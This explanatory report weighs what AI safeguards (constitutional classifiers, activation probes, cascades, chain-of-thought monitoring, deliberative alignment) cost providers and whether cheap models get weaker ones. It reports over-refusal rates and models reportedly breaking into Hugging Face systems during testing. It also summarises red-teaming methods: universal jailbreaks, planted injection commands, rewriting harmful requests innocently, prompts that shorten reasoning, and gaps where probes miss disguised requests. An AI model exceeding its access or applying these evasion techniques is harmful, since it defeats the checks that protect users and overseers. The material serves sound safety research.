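# What Safe Behaviour Costs AI Providers, and Whether Cheaper Products Get Less of It

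## What does safe behaviour cost, and what is a pricing tier?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come in many versions at very different prices. Some are free, and a single company's most expensive model can cost a hundred times as much as its cheapest. Companies try to stop all their models from helping with serious harm. These protections use computing power, slow answers down, can make a model less capable, and sometimes block people with harmless intentions. A company could reduce these drawbacks by protecting its cheap products less. Whether companies do so depends on how large the drawbacks are for each kind of protection, and on what "cheap" means, since a product can be cheap in several ways.

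Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, faced the choice in 2026. In September it released Claude Opus 5.5, which it described as its new leading model, and in October it released Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that costs a fortieth as much for the same amount of text. Anthropic (2026) treats both as able to help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so both run behind automated filters that block such help. The filters on Opus 5.5 are broader and also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm. Haiku 5.5 has the narrower filters that Anthropic had used for an older model, Claude Opus 5. Unlike Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 got only automated tests in this area. Anthropic left out the tests with human experts and participants, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier.

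Anthropic's stated reason for giving Haiku 5.5 a lighter filter was the model's capability, not its price. It judged Haiku 5.5 well below Opus 5.5 in the rare skills needed to make a new biological weapon, and a model that can do less harm arguably needs fewer safeguards. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about cybersecurity when it gave the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 less strict filters than the costlier Claude Fable 5. But small models are both cheap and weak, so an outsider who sees only the lighter filter can't tell whether Anthropic chose it because the model is less dangerous or to save money. A lighter filter can also benefit customers. Haiku 5.5 will help with a wider range of defensive security work than the larger Sonnet 5.5, as Pogorelec reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

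### Tokens and prices

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Training produces a model, and inference is running that model to answer a request. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token takes another round of arithmetic, so longer texts cost the provider more. Larger models generally cost more too, because they do more arithmetic per token.

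Charging by the token passes that cost on to the customer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charges separate rates for the tokens a model reads (input), the tokens it writes (output) and the tokens it has stored from an earlier request. Output tokens often cost five times as much as input tokens, because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but has to write one token at a time. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Summarising a 3,000-word document in 300 words takes about 4,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, which costs about 2.4 cents. The same job costs about 0.06 cents on Haiku 5.5, at the starting prices of $0.10 and $0.50 listed in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*.

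List prices are only a rough guide to what a provider spends, because they include an unknown profit margin or loss. OpenAI labelled one of its autumn 2026 rates promotional. The amount of text in a token also varies between models, and the same text comes to about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on the previous Haiku.

### Four kinds of tier

A tier is one of several versions of an AI service that a company sells at different prices or on different terms. The word covers at least four arrangements, which don't correspond to one another.

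The most familiar kind of pricing tier is based on model size. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, $2 for GPT-6 Sol and 10 cents for GPT-6 Luna. Customers choose small models for speed as much as for price. When it launched GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI wrote that where delay affects the user's experience, "the best model is often not the largest one". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) lists summaries, database queries and live customer support among that model's uses. Expensive products also use small models. For example, a large model may plan a coding job and assign narrower parts of it to small models running in parallel, so a customer who pays for the flagship may be relying on the cheaper model's behaviour without having chosen it.

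Developers have two common ways of making a model cheaper to run. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, so that it learns much of the larger model's skill. Quantization keeps the same model but stores its numbers at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of 16, so that it takes less memory. Either can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

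Members of the public mostly pay by the month or not at all. Gizmodo reported that in June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro came with a $200-a-month plan, while developers paid for GPT-5.5 by the token. A user's plan often determines which model answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 mini to users of its Free and Go plans, and to everyone else once they had used up their allowance of the larger model. In November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the company opened its two newest models in ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. Comparing free with paid service can therefore mean comparing a small model with a large one, which would not show whether the *same* model comes with fewer protections for users who don't pay.

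Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks, in written steps, before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels, from low to max, and the customer pays for the thinking as output. Time and cost can vary widely with effort, even on one cheap model. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) asked that model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. At low effort the drawing took 7 seconds and cost 0.09 cents. At max it took more than five minutes, used 67,647 tokens and cost 3.4 cents, about 36 times as much. A cheaper model at high effort can also cost more to use than a more expensive model at lower effort. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026), Willison showed that the same drawing cost 13.69 cents from GPT-6.2 Sol at max and 11.55 cents from the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra two levels lower.

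Finally, a tier can depend on who the customer is. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same model at the same price, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users fewer restrictions in a sensitive field. OpenAI restricts access to its life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, through a similar programme. These programmes give lighter protection to the customers the company has checked most carefully, which is nearly the opposite of the worry that cheaper products get less protection.

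### The layers of protection

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful output or action by a model. A user may ask for something harmful directly, or try a jailbreak, which is a prompt or strategy that gets a model to help with something it should refuse. In a prompt injection, someone attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads. For example, an email might contain a command in invisible text to forward the user's private messages. A model may also do damage that nobody asked for, such as overwriting a file while it works on a computer.

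The first step is safety training. After a model has learned language from a large amount of text, its developer trains it further to refuse some requests and handle others with care. This training changes the numbers that make up the model, so its effects are present wherever the model is used.

Providers can also put safety instructions in the system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before the user's words. Anthropic writes the system prompt for claude.ai, its chat site. Developers who use Claude through the API, the service for building it into other products, start without one, and Anthropic advises them to add their own safeguards. A prompt is quicker to change than a model's training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this is one reason OpenAI uses the system message for its rules on when a model must ask the user before taking a risky action.

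Providers run classifiers alongside the main model. These are separate models that check prompts or answers and can flag or block them. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads numbers the main model already computes internally, so it adds little work. OpenAI calls its version an activation classifier and runs it with the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, where it can cut off an unsafe answer midway. Providers can also use a cascade, in which a cheap check covers all the traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one.

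Some misuse becomes apparent only over time, for instance when a person splits a harmful project into innocent-looking questions. OpenAI therefore also runs automated systems that search for unsafe patterns across conversations. A provider that finds such a pattern can restrict or close the user's account.

Testing before release shows the company where its other safeguards fail, though it doesn't block anything itself. Experts attack the model by hand, and software runs attacks in bulk. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests.

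Published scores make it easy to confuse how a model behaves on its own, which safeguards run around it, and how thoroughly its maker tested it. OpenAI runs its tests of disallowed content without system-level safeguards, and Anthropic does the same in most of its tests of Claude as an agent (a model that acts, by running code or using websites, instead of only answering). A small model can score well on such tests and still ship with weaker filters. It can also behave well after light testing, but there is then less evidence that it does.

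### Where the costs fall

Classifiers use computing power on every request. Inference overhead is the extra computing cost of running a safeguard, as a percentage of the cost of running the model alone. It depends as much on the model as on the safeguard. Using input prices as a stand-in for cost, a classifier that costs five cents for every million tokens it reads would add 1.25% to the cost of Opus 5.5 and 50% to the cost of Haiku 5.5. Safety instructions in a system prompt also add to the cost of every request, because the model has to read them again, but storing them makes this cheaper. On Opus 5.5, re-reading stored text costs a twentieth of the normal input price.

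A filter also delays every request if it must finish before the user sees anything. Speed has a market price. Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5.5, for example, costs twice the standard rate. An extra half-second doesn't matter to someone who has set a flagship model to work for an hour, but it matters a good deal in live customer support, the sort of product that runs on small models.

The safety tax is the capability a model loses when it is trained to behave safely. The developer incurs this loss once, during training, and it affects every user but doesn't add to the computing bill. Filters can also reduce capability on particular topics. For example, Anthropic set up Claude Fable 5 so that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers queries on some sensitive subjects (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

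Over-refusal means refusing or blocking a legitimate request. It grows with traffic and loses the provider goodwill and sometimes a customer. A classifier typically produces a score, and someone has to set the threshold for blocking. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests. Anthropic chose caution with Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that its classifiers will keep blocking some benign uses while work on their accuracy continues, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also describes a temporarily wider safety margin. OpenAI lets people whose GPT-5.6 prompts are blocked by its filters retry them on a less capable model. The flagship's customers may well therefore face more over-refusal than the small model's. A provider can reduce over-refusal with a better classifier or a second check on doubtful cases,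 but this takes more computing and adds delay.

The remaining costs are safety training, building the classifiers, and paying people to attack the model. A company pays these roughly once per model. It can reuse some of this work, as Anthropic did when it used Opus 5's protections for Haiku 5.5, but an activation probe must be trained separately for each model because each model's internal numbers differ. Testing can also continue after release. OpenAI plans to keep running automated attacks against GPT-5.6 for as long as the model is in use.

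How much a one-off cost adds to the price of a cheap product depends on how many tokens share it. At an assumed $1 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's jailbreak search cost $700,000. Spread over a trillion tokens, that is 70 cents per million, seven times the input price of GPT-6 Luna. Spread over a hundred trillion, it is less than a cent per million. Companies sell small models for high-volume work, so one-off costs can shrink to almost nothing per request. A filter that has to read every request still adds a cost to each one, however high the volume.

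## How much does it cost to run filters around a model?

The fullest public account of a filter's running cost concerns Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are named after the "constitution" Anthropic writes to train them, a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with (college chemistry homework, for instance) and what it may not. Language models turn those rules into many example conversations, and the classifiers learn from these examples.

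The first version, from 2025, had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to the computing cost, or $23.70 for every $100 spent on running the model. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about four more in every thousand.

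### Three redesigns

Some harmful answers look innocent when read without the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking as the model writes, one batch of tokens at a time. They built it from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. Because the old answer classifier was even smaller, the new arrangement cost about 50% more, but people paid to attack the system found serious weaknesses less than half as often.

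To bring the cost down, the team turned to a cascade. A classifier about a third the size of the main one read all the traffic and passed on roughly 10% of it. A flag at this stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal, so the small classifier can be far too suspicious without annoying anyone. The cost of a cascade is:

*cost = first stage + (share escalated × second stage)*

If the second stage costs 1 unit per exchange, this cascade costs 1/3 + (0.1 × 1), or about 0.43 units. That is less than half the cost of sending everything to the large classifier. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the total because it runs on every exchange, so making the large classifier cheaper would save at most the other 23%.

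The cascade's measured cost was 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier's, but a threefold saving came from using a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, made from Claude Haiku 4.5. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade design, somewhat less than the 2.3 that the formula predicts.

The third redesign almost eliminated the 77% by putting an activation probe in the first stage. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get one score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calculated the arithmetic this takes for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, using 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. With one multiplication and one addition per number, the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096 operations per token, or about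 377,000. A separate classifier needs about two operations per token for each of its parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe.

Researchers tested this cheap check on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, using a probe that read the internal numbers of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe let through fewer attacks than the small first-stage classifier and nearly as few as the classifier made from Haiku 4.5. It raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions, but that matters less when a second stage can overrule it. The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, so when a case reaches the second stage, the final system combines their scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

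Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, as a shadow deployment, meaning it scored requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. With a first stage that costs almost nothing, the formula gives a total of 0.055 units, about an eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving the researchers report.

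### How well the cheaper versions held up

The savings only matter if the cheaper filters still protect the model. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $35,000 to break the different versions. Participants got access to the protected model and eight questions about weapons, and tried to find a universal jailbreak. Language models graded the answers against checklists based on an unprotected model's answers. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the unprotected model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

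Attackers sent many more queries to some versions than to others, so the researchers calculated vulnerabilities per query. They left out participants whose queries the classifiers rarely refused, since some people may have signed up to get free access to Claude. The table shows cost relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the first-generation system.

| System | Relative cost | Refusals (% of production traffic) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
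|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Probe-first cascade | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 |

The final system is by far the cheapest and has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. At the two-stage cascade's rate, the same number of queries would have turned up 1.7 on average, which is too close to one to show that the final system is stronger. There is better evidence for reading prompts and answers together. The three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries between them, against 13 in 695,000 for the first generation.

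Between rounds, Anthropic also replaced four of the questions, altered the rewards and gave attackers sample questions with their grading checklists, which probably made the later rounds easier for them. The protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. No participant found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail against either cascade. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

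The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports compares the final rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original 2025 results. The rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that is about a third. The final system also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. These differences are tiny, and the measurements come from different periods and models, but they don't show that the probe reduced over-refusal. It mainly cut the cost by a factor of eight while keeping the protection about as strong.

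### Why the same filter weighs more on a cheap model

A provider deciding whether to filter a product will care less about how one filter compares with another than about how the filter compares with the model it guards:

*overhead = cost of the filter ÷ cost of the model*

For a separate classifier, then, the overhead rises in proportion as the guarded model gets cheaper.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of inference, which implies that Haiku costs about a quarter as much to run. If Haiku instead filtered a model that costs the same to run as itself, checking each token would cost as much as processing it, so the filter would add 100%.

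A probe-first cascade cuts the overhead on a Haiku-priced model from 100% to 5.5% if the probe is almost free and sends 5.5% of the traffic to Haiku. The table below repeats the calculation for other models. All its figures are illustrative, and they assume that the filter and the model process the same text and that the probe escalates 5.5% of the traffic whatever model it guards.

| Model being guarded | Haiku reads everything | Probe first, 5.5% to Haiku |
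|---|---|---|
| Five times the cost of 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 0.3% |
| 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 1.4% |
| As cheap as 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 5.5% |
| A tenth of the cost of 3.5 Haiku | 1,000% | 55% |

Real overheads may be higher than those in the table. Anthropic estimates that its final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of Claude Opus 4.0, which sold for about five times as much as the company's mid-sized Sonnet models. The table gives 0.3% for a model at that level. The gap could come from rounding, the extra work of checking an answer repeatedly as it grows, or the difference between Anthropic's prices and its costs. Scaling Anthropic's 1% by price gives an overhead of about 20% for a Haiku-level model, so a reasonable guess is between 5% and 20%. That is noticeable in a business that competes on price, but much less than the doubling that a full-time Haiku filter would cause.

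The high overhead in the last row assumes that the provider runs one of today's cheapest models with an old, relatively expensive classifier. Providers can use newer, cheaper models for filtering too. If the second stage costs as much per token as the model it guards, the overhead equals the share of traffic escalated, so escalating 5.5% of traffic adds 5.5% at any price level. However, a provider that switches to a cheaper second stage would be relying on a weaker model to judge the hard cases.

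Methods that reuse the guarded model's own computation avoid much of this problem, because they get cheaper along with the model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested how well several of these methods and separate classifiers detected requests for help with biological weapons. A probe with an assumed overhead of 0.1% did better than a separate classifier with an overhead of 2%, but worse than one with an overhead of 9%. They also retrained only the last layer of the large model as a classifier, which shared the rest of the model's computation. With an assumed overhead of 4.25%, this did about as well as a separate classifier with an overhead of 25%. The overheads for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models' design confidential. The researchers hadn't tested these methods against direct attacks, and warned that probes might do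 worse under them.

### What other developers have published

Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions with Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to spot prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. They note that checking every exchange with a similarly capable language model could double the cost, as in the Haiku example above. Their probes had error rates similar to those of language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google used the findings in developing probes that it now runs on public versions of Gemini.

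Their experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is cheaper than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so probes evidently don't need the most expensive model in a family to work. They weighted the different kinds of error and combined them into one score, where lower is better. Flash scored 2.04% as a monitor, the selected probe 2.64%, and the still cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 3.71%. On these tests, a provider that used the smallest language model as its filter to save money would have paid far more than the probe costs and got worse results.

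A cascade of the probe and Flash worked best, making fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper also reports good results from deferring 8% of cases to Flash. This can cost much less than 8% of what it would cost to send every case to Flash if the deferred prompts are short, and some prompts in the test set ran to more than 900,000 tokens. The error bars are wide, so the ranking of the best methods is uncertain.

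The cheap probe was weaker against disguised requests, which is probably where a filter matters most. When a language model had rewritten harmful requests to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't do much to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. A provider that relies on the probe alone saves nearly all the money but gives up some protection against determined attackers, who are a major reason for having a filter even though they account for little of the traffic.

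OpenAI has reported a much higher figure for a different kind of monitoring. In August 2026 it introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work, a few weeks after models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists an expansion of chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. That reasoning can be long, which may partly explain why the overhead is so much higher than for a probe.

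Monitoring of this sort would be hard to carry over to a cheap product unchanged. Suppose it adds 20% to the cost of a flagship model. On a model that costs a hundredth as much, roughly the price gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna, the same monitor reading the same amount of text would cost twenty times as much as the model itself. OpenAI might reasonably decide that Luna doesn't need the monitor because it can't do the things the monitor is there to catch, but the cost would push OpenAI towards that decision even if Luna could do them.

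### Delay

Chatbots usually show their answers as they write them, so developers try to check the text while it streams. Anthropic's exchange classifier does this in batches and can stop an answer partway through, though the user may already have seen the beginning.

The delay a filter adds depends on what it reads. A small classifier can check a prompt in parallel with the main model, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues expect no extra wait for the first word because the classifier is faster. A separate classifier that checks answers always runs at least one step behind, since it can't process a token until the main model has produced it. A probe computes its score alongside the main model's work. A cascade adds a further wait only for the small share of exchanges it escalates.

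Checking a long answer as it streams also creates many chances for a false alarm, because a single high score can cut the answer off. Anthropic's probe therefore averages its score over neighbouring tokens. The researchers found that averaging over about 16 tokens worked best, and that much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through.

A filter that needs very little computation can still slow a model down. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer Reflection AI tested a probe that looks for cyber misuse in its model Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam uses about 23 billion for each token, so in theory the probe adds less than 0.002% to the computation. Reflection AI ran Beam on four graphics processors (GPUs) with 64 simultaneous users, and held back each token until the probe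 had scored it. When the probe shared one of the four GPUs, Beam's output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose by about a third, from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

Moving the probe to a fifth GPU reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But the provider then pays for five GPUs instead of four, and output per GPU falls by about 20%. This costs more than running the probe on the original four GPUs, unless several copies of the model can share the extra one. A provider trying to save money would do better to keep the four GPUs and accept the 4.8% loss of output and the extra tenth of a second. Few people would notice that delay in a chat, though an agent that calls a model hundreds of times in a row would lose perhaps half a minute.

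These costs depend as much on engineering as on the method, and they may well fall. But for now, 4.8% is a better guide than 0.002% to what adding a probe to a busy system would cost a provider.

### Costs outside the percentages

Each of these filters covers a limited field. Anthropic's covers weapons capable of mass harm, while the probes from Google DeepMind and Reflection AI cover cyber misuse. A provider that wants protection in several fields needs several filters or a broader one. Extra probes would cost little to run, but each would send more traffic to the second stage. If three probes each sent it a different 5.5% of traffic, the second stage would handle 16.5% in total and account for most of the filtering cost.

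The percentages also leave out the cost of building the filters. Reflection AI trained its probe on more than a million pieces of conversation, each labelled using several language-model calls. Google DeepMind found that training a probe on very long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, and designed new kinds of probe partly to avoid this. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking Anthropic's final system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues add that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even when the classifier works, so someone has to test the whole system after every change.

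Filters also block some customers by mistake. A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals per million requests. Mistakes are harder to avoid in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Reflection AI's probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, or 5,600 per million, at the setting where it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in its main test. The language-model monitors in the same comparison flagged no more than 0.09% of sessions, though they scored whole sessions while the probe scored every token.

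Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms against missed attacks to decide how sensitive their probes should be. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, reasoning that attacks are very rare and nearly all other users are harmless. A false alarm on a legitimate security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack. Under those weights, a provider would accept many missed attacks to avoid false alarms for the general public, but would tolerate more false alarms for security professionals. The computing overhead of a filter can be as low as 1% on an expensive model, so lost goodwill may well cost the provider more.

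## Does behaving safely require more reasoning or longer prompts?

Filters run outside the model and don't change its reasoning. A provider can also make the model itself respond more safely, by having it reason about the rules before it replies or by giving it longer instructions. Both methods use extra tokens, and customers pay for reasoning tokens at the output rate, which is the highest.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method of that name, which the company uses to train its reasoning models to think about safety. The method teaches a model the text of the company's written policies. In older methods, the policies are used only to label example answers as good or bad, and the model has to work out the rules from the examples. OpenAI starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant policy in the system prompt, collects the model's reasoning and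 answers, and uses a second model that can see the policy to discard the bad ones. It then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. In a final round of training, OpenAI uses the second model's scores to reward good use of this reasoning.

In OpenAI's example, a user writes a request in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The user wants a way to pay for an adult website without the police tracing the payment. OpenAI's o1 decodes the request, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, identifies the trick and refuses. The refusal is one short sentence, but the model writes many times that much reasoning first, and a developer would pay for both.

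Deliberative alignment saves the cost of sending the policy with every request. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) points out that full policies make prompts long and slow to process, and that a model may still miss the instruction that matters. But at Opus 5.5's prices, reading a 2,000-token policy costs only as much as writing 400 tokens of reasoning, or 20 tokens if the provider has stored the policy from an earlier request.

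OpenAI found that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless requests. Since o1 differs from those models in many ways, this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from thinking before each answer. Measuring that requires varying the amount of thinking in a single model.

### Where more thinking helps

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini reasoned when attacked, without giving them extra training against the attacks. Some attacks filled the prompt with examples of a model obeying the attacker. In others, a second language model made up to 25 attempts, revising its attack based on each failure.

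More reasoning helped most when the right behaviour was clear. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage in which an attacker tried to make it answer "42". In another, it had to use a web page to answer a question, and the page contained planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". The attackers' success rate generally fell towards zero as reasoning increased.

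More reasoning did little to stop the attacker that rewrote harmful requests, and the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. For example, it turned a question about hiding suicide plans from crisis helplines into a general question about online privacy. Answering the new question may not break any rule, so thinking longer about the rules gives a model no more reason to refuse. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the result to a mismatch between OpenAI's policies and the grader, which still compared each answer with the original harmful request. This is a fair point about the measurement, but a person with bad intentions could rewrite requests in the same way.

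They also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. The attackers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
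| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

At the highest effort level, a successful attack took about 23 attempts, roughly twice as many as at the lowest, so a patient person could still succeed. With only 20 successes per level, the small differences among the middle three levels could easily be due to chance. Reused prompts worked about as often at level 3 as at level 5, so much of the protection against known attacks came from the first increases in effort.

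Attackers can also shorten a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on the larger o1-preview. A provider can watch for unusually short reasoning, though that means adding another check to the cheaper model. At all but the lowest effort setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive loops.

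### Smaller models and visible reasoning

Both of those models belong to OpenAI. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, 2025) repeated the test on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the reasoning to fixed lengths from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at the limit or adding the word "Wait" if it was about to stop early.

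The results for hidden reasoning were similar. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Its success rate at keeping a secret in its prompt also rose, from around 60% to 80%. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to prompts that told the models to ignore other instructions, because longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to apply that rule. Refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

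More reasoning can therefore make small models somewhat safer, but the full improvement is expensive. At Anthropic's prices for Haiku 5.5, 16,000 tokens of reasoning cost 0.8 cents, which is 160 times the 0.005 cents for 100 tokens. Even with the longer reasoning, a small model would still fail about a quarter of the injection tests.

In experiments, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning added more protection to models that were already fairly robust, which may explain why the benefit varies. Model size didn't explain the difference. Training on attacks made later reasoning more effective, so a provider that does less safety training on a cheap model can't count on longer reasoning to compensate.

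Wu and colleagues also found that long reasoning can do harm if outsiders can read it, as they can with open models and some commercial ones. They counted a failure whenever the reasoning contained the secret or the attacker's content, even if the final answer was safe. By that measure, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If each token has the same small chance *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance of at least one such token in *L* tokens is:

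*chance = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ*

If *p* is 0.01%, the probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. A leaked password does damage wherever it appears, while an injected command that appears in the reasoning but is not followed may do none. Hiding the reasoning avoids some of the problem, but a model that uses tools while reasoning can act on a bad instruction before giving its final answer.

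### Choosing among several answers

A model's output is partly random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on six small open models, which they had trained on safety reasoning written by stronger models. When they sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt, many prompts that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time.

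To find the safer answers, the researchers compared the trained model's internal states with those of the same model before this training. The states tended to be more similar when an answer was unsafe, possibly because the model was reverting to its earlier behaviour. Picking the answer with the least similarity reduced successful attacks by an average of 28.2%, 31.3% and 35.4% on three sets of jailbreaks. Picking at random made almost no difference, and picking the answer the model was most confident in led to more successful attacks.

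Scores fell by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a general knowledge test, though Pathmanathan and Huang call the loss of usefulness minimal. A company would hesitate to accept drops of that size in a product people choose for its quality.

The computing bill is a bigger obstacle. At Haiku 5.5's prices, one 500-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt costs 0.035 cents. Eight answers cost 0.21 cents, because the model reads the prompt once but writes eight times as much. Having the older version of the model read all eight adds at most 0.05 cents, which brings the total to as much as 0.26 cents, more than seven times the cost of one answer. The user also can't see the answer as the model writes it, because the provider has to wait for all eight before choosing one. If a probe selected 5.5% of traffic for this treatment, as in Anthropic's filter, the overhead would fall from about 640% to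 about 35%. That is still more than the 5% to 20% estimated earlier for a probe-first filter on a model at this price.

### Safety instructions in the prompt

Written instructions add a larger percentage to the cost of a request when the question and answer are short. Suppose a 2,000-token safety policy precedes a 200-token question with a 200-token answer. On Opus 5.5, the question and answer cost 0.48 cents and the policy adds 0.8 cents, or 167%. Storing the policy reduces the addition to 0.04 cents, or about 8%. The percentages would be the same on any model with the same ratios between its prices so, unlike a separate classifier, a policy doesn't add a larger percentage to the cost of a request on cheaper models.

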